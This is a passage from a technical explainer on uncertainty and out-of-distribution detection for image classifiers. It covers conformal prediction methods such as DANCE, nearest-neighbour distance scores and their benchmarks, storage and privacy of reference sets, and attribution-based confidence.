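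A method can reach full coverage by always returning every label, so the size of the sets matters too. Size depends heavily on the nonconformity score, as Boman (2026) points out in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*. Two common scores use only the network's class probabilities. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) score a label by adding up the probabilities from the most likely class down to that label. If a network gives 0.6 to "dog", 0.3 to "cat" and 0.1 to "truck", their scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, leaving aside a random term that breaks ties. A cutoff of 0.95 would give the set {dog, cat}. The regularised version, RAPS, adds a penalty for labels far down the list.

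Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, compared these scores on 17 pretrained vision models. RAPS gave smaller sets, but its coverage varied more between classes. They also found that calibrating the models' confidence made the sets from adaptive methods such as RAPS larger, so better-calibrated probabilities do not always give more useful sets.

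### A separate cutoff for each input

Neighbourhood conformal prediction (NCP) keeps a score such as APS or RAPS but changes the cutoff from input to input (Ghosh, Belkhouja and colleagues, *Improving Uncertainty Quantification of Deep Classifiers via Neighborhood Conformal Prediction*, 2023). It computes the cutoff from the calibration examples nearest to the input in the penultimate layer, giving closer ones more weight. An input whose neighbours are easy to classify gets a low cutoff and a small set. Such weighting needs a recalibration step to keep the average coverage guarantee, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), and NCP adjusts its error level until coverage on the calibration set reaches the target. Ghosh and colleagues' main theorem is that if the representation separates the classes well enough, the average cutoff is no higher than the ordinary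 conformal cutoff. On ImageNet, with a 50-layer network and a 90% target, NCP reduced the average set size from 13.24 labels to 6.44 with APS and from 2.94 to 2.54 with RAPS. However, the ordinary sets contained the correct label for 93.8% and 91.8% of the images, and NCP's did for about 90%, so part of the reduction probably came from removing this excess coverage.

### How DANCE builds a set

DANCE uses neighbours for the score itself. It starts with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and takes the representation that CLIP's image encoder produces for each picture. Since CLIP did not learn the user's particular classes, distances in this space may depend on features that don't matter for the task. DANCE therefore fits an adapter, called a recursive feature machine, to labelled pictures. The adapter predicts each class from a weighted sum of similarities to the $n$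 pictures it was fitted on:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i\, K_M(x, x_i)$$

Here $x$ is a representation, the $\beta_i$ are fitted weights, and the similarity $K_M$ falls as the distance $\sqrt{(x-x_i)^\top M (x-x_i)}$ grows. At first $M$ treats all features equally. After each fit, the adapter replaces it with

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \hat{f}(x_i)\, \nabla \hat{f}(x_i)^\top$$

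The gradient $\nabla \hat{f}$ is large in the directions that change the prediction most. Suppose the two features are ear shape and lawn colour, and the prediction changes by 2 for each unit of ear shape but doesn't change with lawn colour. $M$ then has a 4 for ear shape and zeros elsewhere, so a difference of one unit in ear shape counts as a distance of 2, and a difference in lawn colour adds no distance. The adapter repeats the two steps several times and keeps the version that does best on held-out pictures.

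DANCE then searches for neighbours using the learned distance. Its first score is the position at which a candidate label first appears among them. If the five nearest examples are cat, cat, dog, cat and truck, "cat" scores 1, "dog" 3 and "truck" 5. DANCE computes this score for the true label of every calibration picture and finds the cutoff in the usual way. If the cutoff is 3, each new picture's set contains the distinct labels of its three nearest neighbours. A label that is missing from the 100 nearest neighbours gets an infinite score. If the true label is missing too often during calibration, the cutoff is also infinite and each new picture's set contains every class.

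DkNN counts how many neighbours have a label, whereas DANCE adds a label to the prediction set if even one neighbour has it. This should help with classes that have few examples, but one mislabelled neighbour can also add a wrong label.

The second score, based on the density of the neighbours, uses the 50 nearest and tends to admit groups of related labels. DANCE builds a set from each score and keeps only the labels that are in both. It divides the permitted error between them:

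$$\varepsilon_{\text{density}} = \lambda\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} = (1-\lambda)\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the density set may miss the true label up to 2% of the time and the rank set up to 3%. The combined set misses it only when at least one of them does, so at most 5% of the time. If both sometimes miss it on the same picture, the error rate is below 5% and the sets are larger than necessary.

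DANCE selects $\lambda$ from eleven values using part of the calibration data, favouring small prediction sets with some weight on even coverage across classes. According to one line of the appendix, this selection uses the test pictures, which would give DANCE an unfair advantage, but the main text contradicts that line and it is probably a mistake.

### Results on eleven datasets

DANCE's developers tested it on ImageNet, two related collections of sketches and artistic renditions, and eight narrower datasets of satellite pictures, cars, food, pets, flowers, common objects, textures and human actions. They used only the test pictures from each dataset, with 40% for fitting the adapter, 40% for calibration and 20% for evaluation. They ran the tests with two versions of CLIP, one with a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) and one with a 101-layer residual network.

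APS, RAPS, NCP and the DkNN baseline all used the same adapter as DANCE. The DkNN baseline searched only one layer, with 75 neighbours as in the 2018 paper. Conf-OT, which needs no adapter, compares pictures with written class names and was much less accurate. The table gives averages over the datasets at a target coverage of 95%. The class-wise violation is the average difference, in percentage points, between each class's coverage and the target.

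| Method | Labels per set, ViT | Coverage, ViT | Class-wise violation, ViT | Labels per set, ResNet | Class-wise violation, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANCE | 4.96 | 96.3% | 5.36 | 8.07 | 5.63 |
| Rank score only | 4.77 | 95.8% | 5.79 | 8.47 | 5.96 |
| Density score only | 8.20 | 96.5% | 5.35 | 9.96 | 5.43 |
| DkNN, one layer | 7.50 | 96.7% | 5.27 | 11.58 | 5.02 |
| APS | 5.28 | 95.2% | 5.95 | 8.96 | 5.98 |
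| RAPS | 5.29 | 95.2% | 5.98 | 8.98 | 6.00 |
| NCP with RAPS | 5.81 | 95.8% | 5.72 | 8.85 | 5.66 |
| Conf-OT with RAPS | 8.10 | 95.3% | 5.80 | 11.57 | 5.86 |

DkNN, the older method, had the lowest class-wise violation on both networks. It also gave slightly smaller sets than DANCE on the satellite pictures (1.04 labels compared with 1.08), but DANCE's sets were about a third smaller on average. At a target of 90%, DANCE had smaller sets and a slightly lower violation than DkNN, 8.44 compared with 8.80 on the transformer.

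The class-wise violation is a poor measure of quality at 95% coverage. A method that always returned every label would have a violation of exactly 5.0, lower than any in the table. Chance also has a large effect on the ImageNet results, because the evaluation had only about ten pictures per class. Even a method that covered every class at exactly 95% would have a measured violation of about 6.0 there, so differences of a few tenths, such as that between DANCE's 6.45 and DkNN's 6.65, mean little.

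DkNN's larger average set size came mostly from the sketches, the flowers and the common objects. On flowers, its sets averaged 7.04 labels and DANCE's averaged 1.00. Part of the reason may be that DkNN used 75 neighbours, a number Papernot and McDaniel had chosen for datasets with many more examples per class. The flowers dataset had only about ten reference pictures per class, so even a perfect search had to take most of the neighbours from other classes. Using fewer neighbours might have narrowed the gap, but this can't be the whole explanation, because ImageNet had only about 20 reference pictures per class and the two methods were close on it, at 11.52 and 10.75 labels.

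DANCE's single label for each flower was also less accurate than the adapter's own top prediction. It was right 94.9% of the time, compared with 96.1% for the adapter, so a user would have done better to rely on the adapter's prediction than on the set.

The comparison with APS is closer. DANCE's smaller average on the transformer comes almost entirely from the sketches and textures, and on ImageNet itself APS averaged only 8.04 labels. At a target of 90%, APS averaged 2.23 labels on the transformer and 3.13 on the residual network, compared with 2.49 and 4.11 for DANCE. Some of that difference arises because DANCE covered about 93% of the pictures rather than the target 90%. A user who wants the smallest sets at 90% has little reason to choose DANCE over APS.

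On the artistic renditions, NCP covered 93.6% of the pictures, short of its 95% target. Chance alone would not normally produce a shortfall this large with 6,000 test pictures.

### What the guarantee covers

DANCE's proof requires the neighbours to come from a reference set that is separate from the calibration set. To save data, the main experiments used the calibration pictures for both purposes and left each picture out of its own neighbour search, so the proof does not strictly apply to the results above. Another experiment used separate reference and calibration sets on the three ImageNet collections. Coverage met the target either way, and the prediction sets were usually similar in size, but for sketches at the 90% target they grew from an average of 6.42 labels to 8.12 when the data were separated.

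Even with separate sets, the guarantee holds only on average over inputs that are exchangeable with the calibration data, not for each input. DkNN's limit on false alarms likewise did not apply to each type of traffic sign. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, point out that sets can reach 90% coverage overall and still fail for the hardest tenth of patients, where a doctor needs them most. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the chosen rate for every input and still produce useful sets.

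Kaur and colleagues found that ordinary conformal prediction misses the true label most often when the network is confident and wrong. They therefore let the cutoff depend on the softmax confidence and the trust score. To test this, they grouped pictures by confidence and by how highly the network ranked the true class, and measured how far each group's coverage was from 90%. On ImageNet the average gap fell from 33.1 to 23.7 points, but the sets grew from 4.32 labels to 22.36. Kaur and colleagues describe the sets as "not significantly larger", although these were about five times as large. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the gap fell from 25.6 to 22.1 points and the sets grew only from 14.17 labels to 15.98. On photographs of skin conditions, coverage for the skin type with the lowest coverage rose only from 86% to 87%.

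The guarantee also no longer applies when the inputs change, as with the scans from unfamiliar machines in the temperature-scaling example. Coverage can then fall below 95% without any visible sign in the sets. DANCE's results on sketches and artistic renditions do not test this, because its developers refitted the adapter and recalibrated the cutoffs on pictures of the same kind. In the tests by Fillioux and colleagues, APS kept its coverage best when the pictures changed, but its sets were larger.

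Weighting calibration examples by their similarity to the new input may reduce the damage. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024) does this for text, but its coverage bound includes a term for how much the calibration and test distributions differ. That term is hard to estimate, so a user can't tell how far the actual coverage might fall below the target.

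## Nearest neighbours on ImageNet, and why the training data must be kept

On ImageNet, DANCE searched only about 20 reference pictures per class. The full training set has 1,281,167 pictures, about 1,280 per class, and a method that searches them all must keep a representation of each. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether searching the full set is practical and how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs.

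### Why the weights are not enough

A trained network can classify a new picture without its training data because its weights contain a decision rule. But neighbour scores depend on where the training examples lay, which the weights do not record.

The one-dimensional example had cats at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5 and dogs at 4.0 and 5.0. A classifier can separate them with a single number, a boundary at 3.25. Another training set, with its highest cat at 0.5 and its lowest dog at 6.0, gives the same boundary. Both classifiers call a picture at 3.0 a cat. In the first set, the nearest cat is 0.5 away and the nearest dog 1.0, so the trust score is 2. In the second, the distances are 2.5 and 3.0, so the score is 1.2. The boundary alone is therefore not enough to compute the trust score.

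Deep networks have many more weights, but the problem is the same. In the simplified case with round clusters, the final layer kept the comparison between the classes, but the term for distance from all of them cancelled. Some networks also store the average and spread of each feature for internal normalisation, but these do not show where individual examples lay. The weights are also too few to hold a full copy of the training representations. ResNet-50, the 50-layer network that Sun and colleagues used, has 25.6 million weights, while its penultimate-layer representations of the ImageNet training set contain 2.6 billion numbers.

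Jiang and colleagues allow the reference set to be any labelled examples, such as validation data, instead of the training set. A hospital could use scans from its own machines. The score would then measure how well a new scan fits the hospital's scans, which may be more useful than how well it fits the training data.

Training pushes the network to classify its training examples correctly, so their representations often lie closer to the centre of their class than those of new pictures do. An ordinary new picture can therefore look slightly unusual compared with them. MACEst avoids this problem by using held-out examples, but the network then can't be trained on those examples.

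A small reference set makes distances longer and less stable, and it may contain no example of a rare type, such as the hairless cats. The error bound for the trust score's filter gives some idea of the effect. Its first term is proportional to $n^{-1/(2d)}$, so keeping 1% of the examples multiplies that term by $100^{1/(2d)}$, which is 3.2 for data that vary in two dimensions and 1.12 for data that vary in twenty. The small increase in twenty dimensions is not very reassuring, because the bound is already loose there.

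Wrong labels also matter more when there are few examples. ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures would make a convenient reference set, with 50 per class. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 of these pictures that an earlier review had not assigned to any class. They confirmed that 655, or about two for every three classes, show something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One picture labelled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, a different fish. A single picture like this can be enough to change an unfiltered trust score.

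### The distance to the k-th neighbour

Despite the similar name, the method of Sun and colleagues is much simpler than DkNN. It uses only the penultimate layer and ignores the neighbours' labels. If $\phi(x)$ is the representation of picture $x$, the method scales it to length 1:

$$z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert}$$

It does the same for every training picture and finds the distance $r_k(z)$ from $z$ to the $k$-th nearest of them. It accepts the picture as familiar if $r_k(z)$ is at most a threshold, which the user typically sets so that 95% of familiar pictures pass. Neither step needs examples of unfamiliar pictures.

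The scaling is essential because networks tend to give familiar pictures longer representations than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose a familiar picture and its neighbour both have length 10 and are 40 degrees apart. The distance between them is 6.8. An unfamiliar picture of length 2 that is 80 degrees from a neighbour of length 5 is only 5.1 away, so it looks more familiar. After scaling, the distances are 0.68 and 1.29, so the familiar picture is closer to its neighbour, as it should be. In a test on ImageNet, leaving out the scaling raised the share of unfamiliar pictures that the method accepted by about 61 percentage points, to nearly all of them.

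Sun and colleagues also relate the rule to a density estimate. With $n$ stored examples in $m$ dimensions and a constant $c$, the estimated density of familiar data at $z$ is

$$\hat{p}(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{m-1}}$$

The exponent is $m-1$ because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. A short distance means a high density. A suitable distance threshold provably makes the same decisions as the Bayes-optimal rule calculated from the estimated density, provided that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely everywhere outside the dense region. That assumption favours the method, because real unfamiliar pictures often resemble familiar ones.

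### Results on ImageNet

The main test used ResNet-50, whose penultimate layer has 2,048 dimensions, with $k$ set to 1,000. The unfamiliar pictures came from iNaturalist (wildlife), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures. Their categories do not overlap with ImageNet's. The false positive rate in the table is the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones, so random scores would have a rate of 95%. The energy score combines all the logits. Supervised contrastive training pulls the representations of each class together and pushes different classes apart.

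| Training | Score | False positive rate | AUROC | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax confidence | 66.95% | 81.99% | 7.04 ms |
| Ordinary | Energy | 58.41% | 86.17% | 7.04 ms |
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis distance | 87.43% | 55.47% | 35.83 ms |
| Ordinary | Neighbour distance | 54.68% | 84.37% | 10.31 ms |
| Ordinary | Neighbour distance, 1% of the data | 54.32% | 84.59% | 7.04 ms |
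| Contrastive | Mahalanobis distance | 63.24% | 80.09% | 28.31 ms |
| Contrastive | Neighbour distance | 38.47% | 90.91% | 10.47 ms |
| Contrastive | Neighbour distance, 1% of the data | 39.18% | 90.55% | 7.04 ms |

With ordinary training, the neighbour distance's advantage over softmax confidence came almost entirely from Textures, where it accepted 10.90% of the pictures and softmax confidence accepted 68.00%. On the other three collections, the averages were 68.9% for the neighbour distance and 66.6% for softmax confidence. A close-up of a woven or cracked surface looks unlike any ImageNet object, whereas a wild plant or a room may closely resemble ImageNet pictures.

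Contrastive training made a much larger difference. Sun and colleagues report that their method then beat the best competing method by 18 points, but that competitor used the network with ordinary training. Mahalanobis distance on the same contrastive network is a fairer comparison, and the neighbour distance had a false positive rate 24.77 points lower. Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class has a bell-shaped distribution, and the representations failed a statistical test for this. The neighbour distance does not assume this, and it also beat Mahalanobis distance on all four collections with a Vision Transformer. These results show that distances to individual examples can be more informative than a summary that fits the data poorly, but they do not show that distances are better than logits on the same contrastive network.

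### Keeping one picture in a hundred

When Sun and colleagues searched a random 1% of the training pictures, about 13 per class, and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10, the false positive rate changed by less than a percentage point on both networks. This works because the density formula depends on $k$ and $n$ only through the ratio $k/n$, which stayed the same.

A count of 10 is noisier than a count of 1,000, but the noise hardly affects the distance. Suppose the representations vary in about 20 directions and chance makes the estimated density 30% too high. The distance would be only about 1% too short, because 1.3^(1/20) ≈ 1.013.

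The result does not directly apply to scores that use labels. For a trust score, removing 99% of the examples may remove the only one in a class that resembles the new picture. DkNN would have the same difficulty it had on the flowers dataset unless the user also chose a much smaller $k$.

### Newer benchmarks

A broader comparison a year later, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), was less favourable to the neighbour distance. It covered nearly 40 methods on CIFAR and ImageNet, and divided the unfamiliar pictures into near ones, which detectors find hard to tell from the familiar classes, and far ones, which are easier. On CIFAR-10, the neighbour distance had the highest AUROC for near pictures among the methods that work on an already trained network, 90.6% compared with 88.0% for softmax confidence. On ImageNet, it ranked fifteenth of 19 such methods for near pictures, with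 an AUROC of 71.1% compared with 76.0% for softmax confidence, and seventh for far pictures, with 90.2% compared with 85.2%.

*COMBOOD* (2026) nevertheless describes the neighbour distance as the best of these methods on both near and far pictures. The 2023 ImageNet results contradict this, so COMBOOD's improvement over the neighbour distance on most datasets is weaker evidence than an improvement over the leading method would be.

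The neighbour distance also does worse than some other scores in other recent tests. On near pictures, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists AUROCs of 74.1% and 71.6% for the neighbour distance on two transformers, compared with 73.5% and 76.8% for softmax confidence. The paper's own method, which replaces the stored examples with boxes around clusters of them, reached 82.3% and 83.0%. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, the neighbour distance had an average false positive rate of 29.1%, compared with 14.0% for a method called GRAM. GRAM was among the weakest methods on ImageNet in 2023, so rankings depend heavily on the data.

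Rozumnyi and colleagues ran the hardest test, using their 655 mislabelled ImageNet pictures as the unfamiliar ones. These come from the same source as the familiar pictures, so a detector can't rely on differences in collection method. The table gives the false positive rate for the neighbour distance, softmax confidence and the best of the 21 detectors on each network.

| Network | Neighbour distance | Softmax confidence | Best detector |
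|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.5% | 85.8% | 80.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 85.5% | 78.0% | 73.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.4% | 78.0% | 69.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 78.6% | 77.3% | 67.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.5% | 78.3% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 76.0% | 79.1% | 68.7% |
| EVA02-L | 75.3% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 84.0% | 80.2% | 64.4% |

The neighbour distance had a lower false positive rate than softmax confidence only on DINOv2. With 655 pictures, each rate has a margin of error of up to 3.9 points, so the smaller gaps mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. By AUROC, the neighbour distance beat softmax confidence on two other networks, ConvNeXtV2 and EVA02. Similarity to a single average per class had a lower false positive rate than the neighbour distance on all eight networks, so keeping every example had no advantage here.

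A likely reason is that the unfamiliar pictures show close relatives of ImageNet classes. The network represents an unfamiliar fish much like the fish it was trained on, so the unfamiliar fish has close neighbours. The training set may also contain similar labelling mistakes. If people labelled other Denison barbs in the training set as electric rays, the barb in the test would have other barbs as neighbours.

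Better representations help in some cases. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several large pretrained networks on easier unfamiliar pictures, such as wildlife, scenes and textures, using neighbour distance as one of the scores. DINOv2 did best by a large margin without further training. But on the mislabelled ImageNet pictures, the newer and larger DINOv3 did not do better than DINOv2 with neighbour distance.

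### Storage and search

Each ImageNet representation from ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers. At four bytes per number, the full reference set takes

$$1{,}281{,}167 \times 2{,}048 \times 4 \approx 10.5 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or about 100 times as much as the network's weights. The labels add almost nothing, since two bytes each come to 2.6 megabytes. The table below compares the options at the same precision.

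| Stored data | Size |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50's weights | 0.1 GB |
| Penultimate layer, all training pictures | 10.5 GB |
| Penultimate layer, reduced to 256 dimensions | 1.3 GB |
| Penultimate layer, 5% of the pictures | 0.5 GB |
| Penultimate layer, 1% of the pictures | 0.1 GB |
| Four main blocks, averaged over positions | 19.7 GB |
| First convolutional layer, in full | 4,100 GB |

The last two rows show why it matters how a method uses hidden layers. Papernot and McDaniel stored the output of every layer, which is feasible for small pictures of digits, but the first convolutional layer of ResNet-50 alone produces 802,816 numbers per picture. DAC averages each feature over all positions, which reduces these to 64 numbers but discards where in the picture each pattern appeared.

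An exact search compares the new picture with every stored one, which takes about 2.6 billion multiplications on the full ImageNet set. ResNet-50 needs roughly 4 billion to process the picture. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the network took 7 milliseconds and the exact search added about 3.3 milliseconds. Reading the 10.5 gigabytes of stored data in 3.3 milliseconds would require a speed of about 3,200 gigabytes per second, more than an ordinary graphics processor of the time could manage. Sun and colleagues therefore probably searched for many pictures at once, so that they shared each read. Searching for a single picture could take longer.

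Approximate search saves time by examining only part of the reference set. One common type groups the stored representations into clusters and searches only those nearest to the new input. DkNN uses another type, hashing. Either may miss some true neighbours. Mandelbaum and Weinshall cite a method that finds 99% of them and runs 10 to 100 times faster than an exact search. If $k$ is 1,000, missing 1% means using roughly the 1,010th neighbour instead of the 1,000th, which hardly changes the distance.

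A trust score is more sensitive because a single missed neighbour can change it. Missing the nearest example of the predicted class lowers the score and can cause a false alarm. Missing the nearest example of another class is more dangerous because it raises the score and can hide a mistake. Approximate search also saves no memory by itself, since the method still needs all the representations and an index.

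Reducing the number of dimensions, for example with PCA, saves both memory and time. If $u$ is the part of a representation that PCA keeps and $v$ the part that it drops, the squared distance between two pictures is

$$\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert^2 = \lVert u_1 - u_2 \rVert^2 + \lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2$$

and PCA removes the second term. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar picture both differ from their nearest neighbour by 0.3 in the directions that PCA keeps, and by 0.1 and 0.8 in the others. Their full distances are 0.32 and 0.85, but after PCA both are 0.3. This loss can matter in practice. ViM, a detector that measures how far an input extends outside the main directions and combines this with the logits, had an AUROC of 92.7% on far ImageNet pictures in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, compared with 90.2% for the neighbour distance. CANARY's gains also came from directions that PCA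 would drop first.

Subsampling is simpler, and a random 1% was enough for the neighbour distance. Mandelbaum and Weinshall used more selective methods to cut the training data to 5%. One of them, condensed nearest neighbours, keeps enough examples to classify the others correctly. It tends to keep examples near the boundaries between classes, so a typical picture from the middle of a class may lose its closest neighbours. The method therefore suits a vote among neighbours better than a measure of distance to them. Mandelbaum and Weinshall found that the remaining examples took much less space than their networks, but on ImageNet, 5% of the representations would still take about five times as much space as ResNet-50.

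They also estimated that searching a million images, each represented by 1,000 numbers, would take "at most 5M floating-point operations". An exact search needs a billion multiplications. Keeping 5% of the examples reduces this to 50 million, and a tenfold saving from approximate search reduces it to 5 million, so the estimate depends on both savings. Combining them is optimistic, because approximate search saves less when there are fewer examples to skip. Their tests of the 5% figure also used much smaller datasets.

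Mandelbaum and Weinshall then compare the 5 million operations with networks of 2 to 30 million parameters. The parameter count greatly understates a network's work, because a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the picture. Their conclusion is therefore more reliable than their estimate. Even the exact search, at a billion multiplications, takes less work than running ResNet-50 once.

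### Privacy, deletion and missing data

A hospital may be allowed to share a classifier but not the scans it was trained on. Whoever receives the classifier can compute softmax confidence but not a trust score, unless they have labelled scans of their own. The hospital could send representations instead of scans, but these may reveal more about the scans than the hospital expects.

Someone who has the network and a stored representation $z$ can try to recover the training picture by starting with any picture and altering it step by step to reduce $\lVert f(x) - z \rVert^2$, where $f(x)$ is the altered picture's representation. Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack does almost this with first-layer representations, but it was designed to fool DkNN, so it is only indirect evidence of a privacy risk. The risk is probably greatest for early layers, which keep the most detail. A penultimate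 representation discards much of that detail, so the search may end at a different picture with nearly the same representation. Even then, the stored label could reveal a diagnosis if someone can link it to a patient.

The scores can also leak information. An unfiltered trust score is infinite for any scan in the reference set that the classifier labels correctly. Anyone who has a copy of a patient's scan and can query the system could use this to check whether the patient was in the data. The distance to the 1,000th neighbour reveals much less. DkNN's explanations leak information more directly, because they would show the user other patients' scans.

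European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A reference set makes part of this easier. The hospital can delete one patient's representation and label from the set, the search index and any copies, so that later searches no longer find them. It must also recalculate any thresholds or calibration scores that depended on them. The network's weights don't change, so they may still reflect the deleted scan, and so may the other representations, because the same network produced them. Removing that influence completely would require retraining the network without the scan and then recalculating the whole reference set.

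A complete reference set is rarely possible for a language model. Every position in the training text is an example, and its label is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Suppose the training text has ten trillion tokens and the model represents each position with 4,096 numbers of two bytes each. The reference set would take up 82 million gigabytes, nearly eight million times as much as ImageNet's. Many developers also publish a model's weights but not its training text, so outsiders could not build the reference set even if they could store it.

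A classifier built on a large pretrained network needs to keep much less of the training data. Rozumnyi and colleagues left DINOv3's weights unchanged and trained only a final layer on ImageNet. DINOv3 was trained on LVD-1689M, whose name indicates about 1.7 billion images, but the ImageNet training images can serve as the reference set for the new task. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise leaves pretrained language models such as BERT unchanged, and averages the representations of a text's tokens so that each text needs only one vector. The film-review classifier that Hashimoto and colleagues tested also needed only the reviews used to train it for that task.

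A smaller reference set also changes the meaning of "unfamiliar". DINOv3 may have learned from many pictures of Denison barbs, but the detector should still flag a barb because it is outside ImageNet's classes. The smaller set works here because the task has a fixed list of classes and a labelled set that covers them, whereas a chatbot that answers open-ended questions has neither.

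## Attribution-based confidence and other ways to do without the training data

A hospital that receives a classifier without the scans it was trained on has no reference set, and it may have no labelled scans of its own. Jha and colleagues designed attribution-based confidence for this situation. The method needs only the trained network and the new input. It erases parts of the input that mattered to the prediction and counts how often the predicted label stays the same. Other methods use the training data once and then keep something much smaller, either averages for each class or a fitted predictor of the network's errors.

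### Erasing the evidence for a prediction

The method starts from attributions, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features of the input. In a picture, the features are the pixel values. One common technique, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x^b$, such as a black picture, to the real input $x$. The attribution of feature $j$ is the feature's total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

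$$A_j(x) = (x_j - x^b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x^b + t(x - x^b)\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the logit of the predicted class. Jha and colleagues then divide each attribution by the value of its feature. With a baseline of zero, this leaves the average gradient, which estimates how sensitive the prediction is to that feature. The method picks features with probability

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

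and sets them to their baseline values. The confidence is the share of altered inputs that keep the original label.

Suppose a linear classifier labels a picture "cat" based on four features. The logit for "cat" is 1.9, and the logit for "dog" is always 1.0. The table shows roughly how many times in 100 samples the method alters each feature.

| Feature | Value | Attribution | Attribution / value | Samples | "Cat" logit without it |
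|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Whiskers | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 | 1.6 |
| Tail | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Green lawn | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.5 |

Only losing the ears changes the label to "dog", so 50 of the 100 samples keep the label and the confidence is 0.50. If the method chose all four features equally often, the confidence would be 0.75. This is why Jha and colleagues call their estimate conservative. With 100 samples, chance can move the result by about 0.10 in either direction.

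The score is not a probability that the prediction is right. If the logit for "dog" were 0.8 instead of 1.0, no single erasure would change the label, so the confidence would rise from 0.50 to 1, while softmax confidence would rise only from 0.71 to 0.75.

### What the method assumes

The derivation assumes that the attributions add up to the difference between the input's logit and the baseline's, which is 1.9 in the example. Integrated gradients has this property, apart from numerical error. The derivation also assumes that a feature's average gradient hardly changes when the feature does. This holds exactly for a linear classifier but only approximately for a deep network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that such systems are safe, accepts that the score is a conservative estimate if the attributions accurately reflect each feature's contribution,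 but says a developer would have to justify this.

Dividing by the feature's value is questionable even in the linear case, because the result measures sensitivity to a small change, whereas the method removes the feature entirely. Erasing the lawn lowers the logit by 0.4 and erasing the whiskers lowers it by only 0.3, yet the method tests the whiskers three times as often.

Black pixels cause another difficulty when the baseline is black. Their value is zero, so the ratio is undefined, and setting them to the baseline changes nothing. On white digits against a black background, the method can therefore erase parts of a stroke but can't add one. It could be used to test whether an 8 easily becomes a 3, but not the reverse. A different baseline, such as a set of random pictures, would avoid this.

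The algorithm also does not specify how many features to alter in each sample. The probabilities add up to one, so altering each feature independently with its own probability would change one feature per sample on average. Altering a single pixel will rarely change the label of a photograph, so the experiments probably altered many at once. Confidence tends to fall as more features are altered, so two users with different settings could get very different scores from the same network.

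### Tests on digits, clothing and stickers

Jha and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by up to 50 degrees, some of them on new backgrounds, and found that average confidence fell along with accuracy. They then gave the digit network pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and letters from NotMNIST.

| Pictures | Share with a confidence above 0.85 |
|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 70% |
| NotMNIST letters | 26% |
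| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 19% |

The score is clearly informative, but a threshold of 0.85 would reject 30% of ordinary digits and still accept about a quarter of the letters. Lowering the threshold to accept 95% of the digits, the usual standard in tests of out-of-distribution detection, would also accept more letters and clothing. Of the attribution methods, DeepSHAP, which approximates a fair division of credit from game theory, did slightly better on the unfamiliar pictures than integrated gradients, which did better than plain gradients.

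On ImageNet, Jha and colleagues tested FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which searches for a small change that moves an image across the decision boundary. They also added adversarial patches, conspicuous stickers that make a network classify the image as the wrong object, to 1,000 photographs. The banana and toaster patches had a size of 25%, and the baseball patch was 50 by 50 pixels. Confidence was low for most of the attacked pictures, but the paper plots the distribution of scores and gives no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

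A photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat, shows why the method works well on patches. The network still recognised the boat after the pixels with the top 4% of attributions were removed. With a banana patch on the picture, the network predicted "banana", but removing high-attribution pixels often changed the prediction back to "yawl", because the evidence for the banana was concentrated in a small area while the evidence for the boat was spread out. But a correct prediction can also depend on one small detail, and it would then get a low score.

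None of these attacks targeted the confidence score. Jha and colleagues argue that fooling a network and its confidence measure together is harder than fooling the network alone. This is plausible, but they did not test it. DkNN also looked fairly strong until attackers targeted its neighbours, and Jha and colleagues cite work showing that small changes to an input can alter its attributions.

An unfamiliar input can get a high score even without an attacker. Like softmax confidence, the score depends on how close the input is to a decision boundary, not on whether it resembles the training data. If the network places an unfamiliar animal far inside the region it labels "cat", most erasures won't change the label. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that a system would probably also need a separate check on its surroundings.

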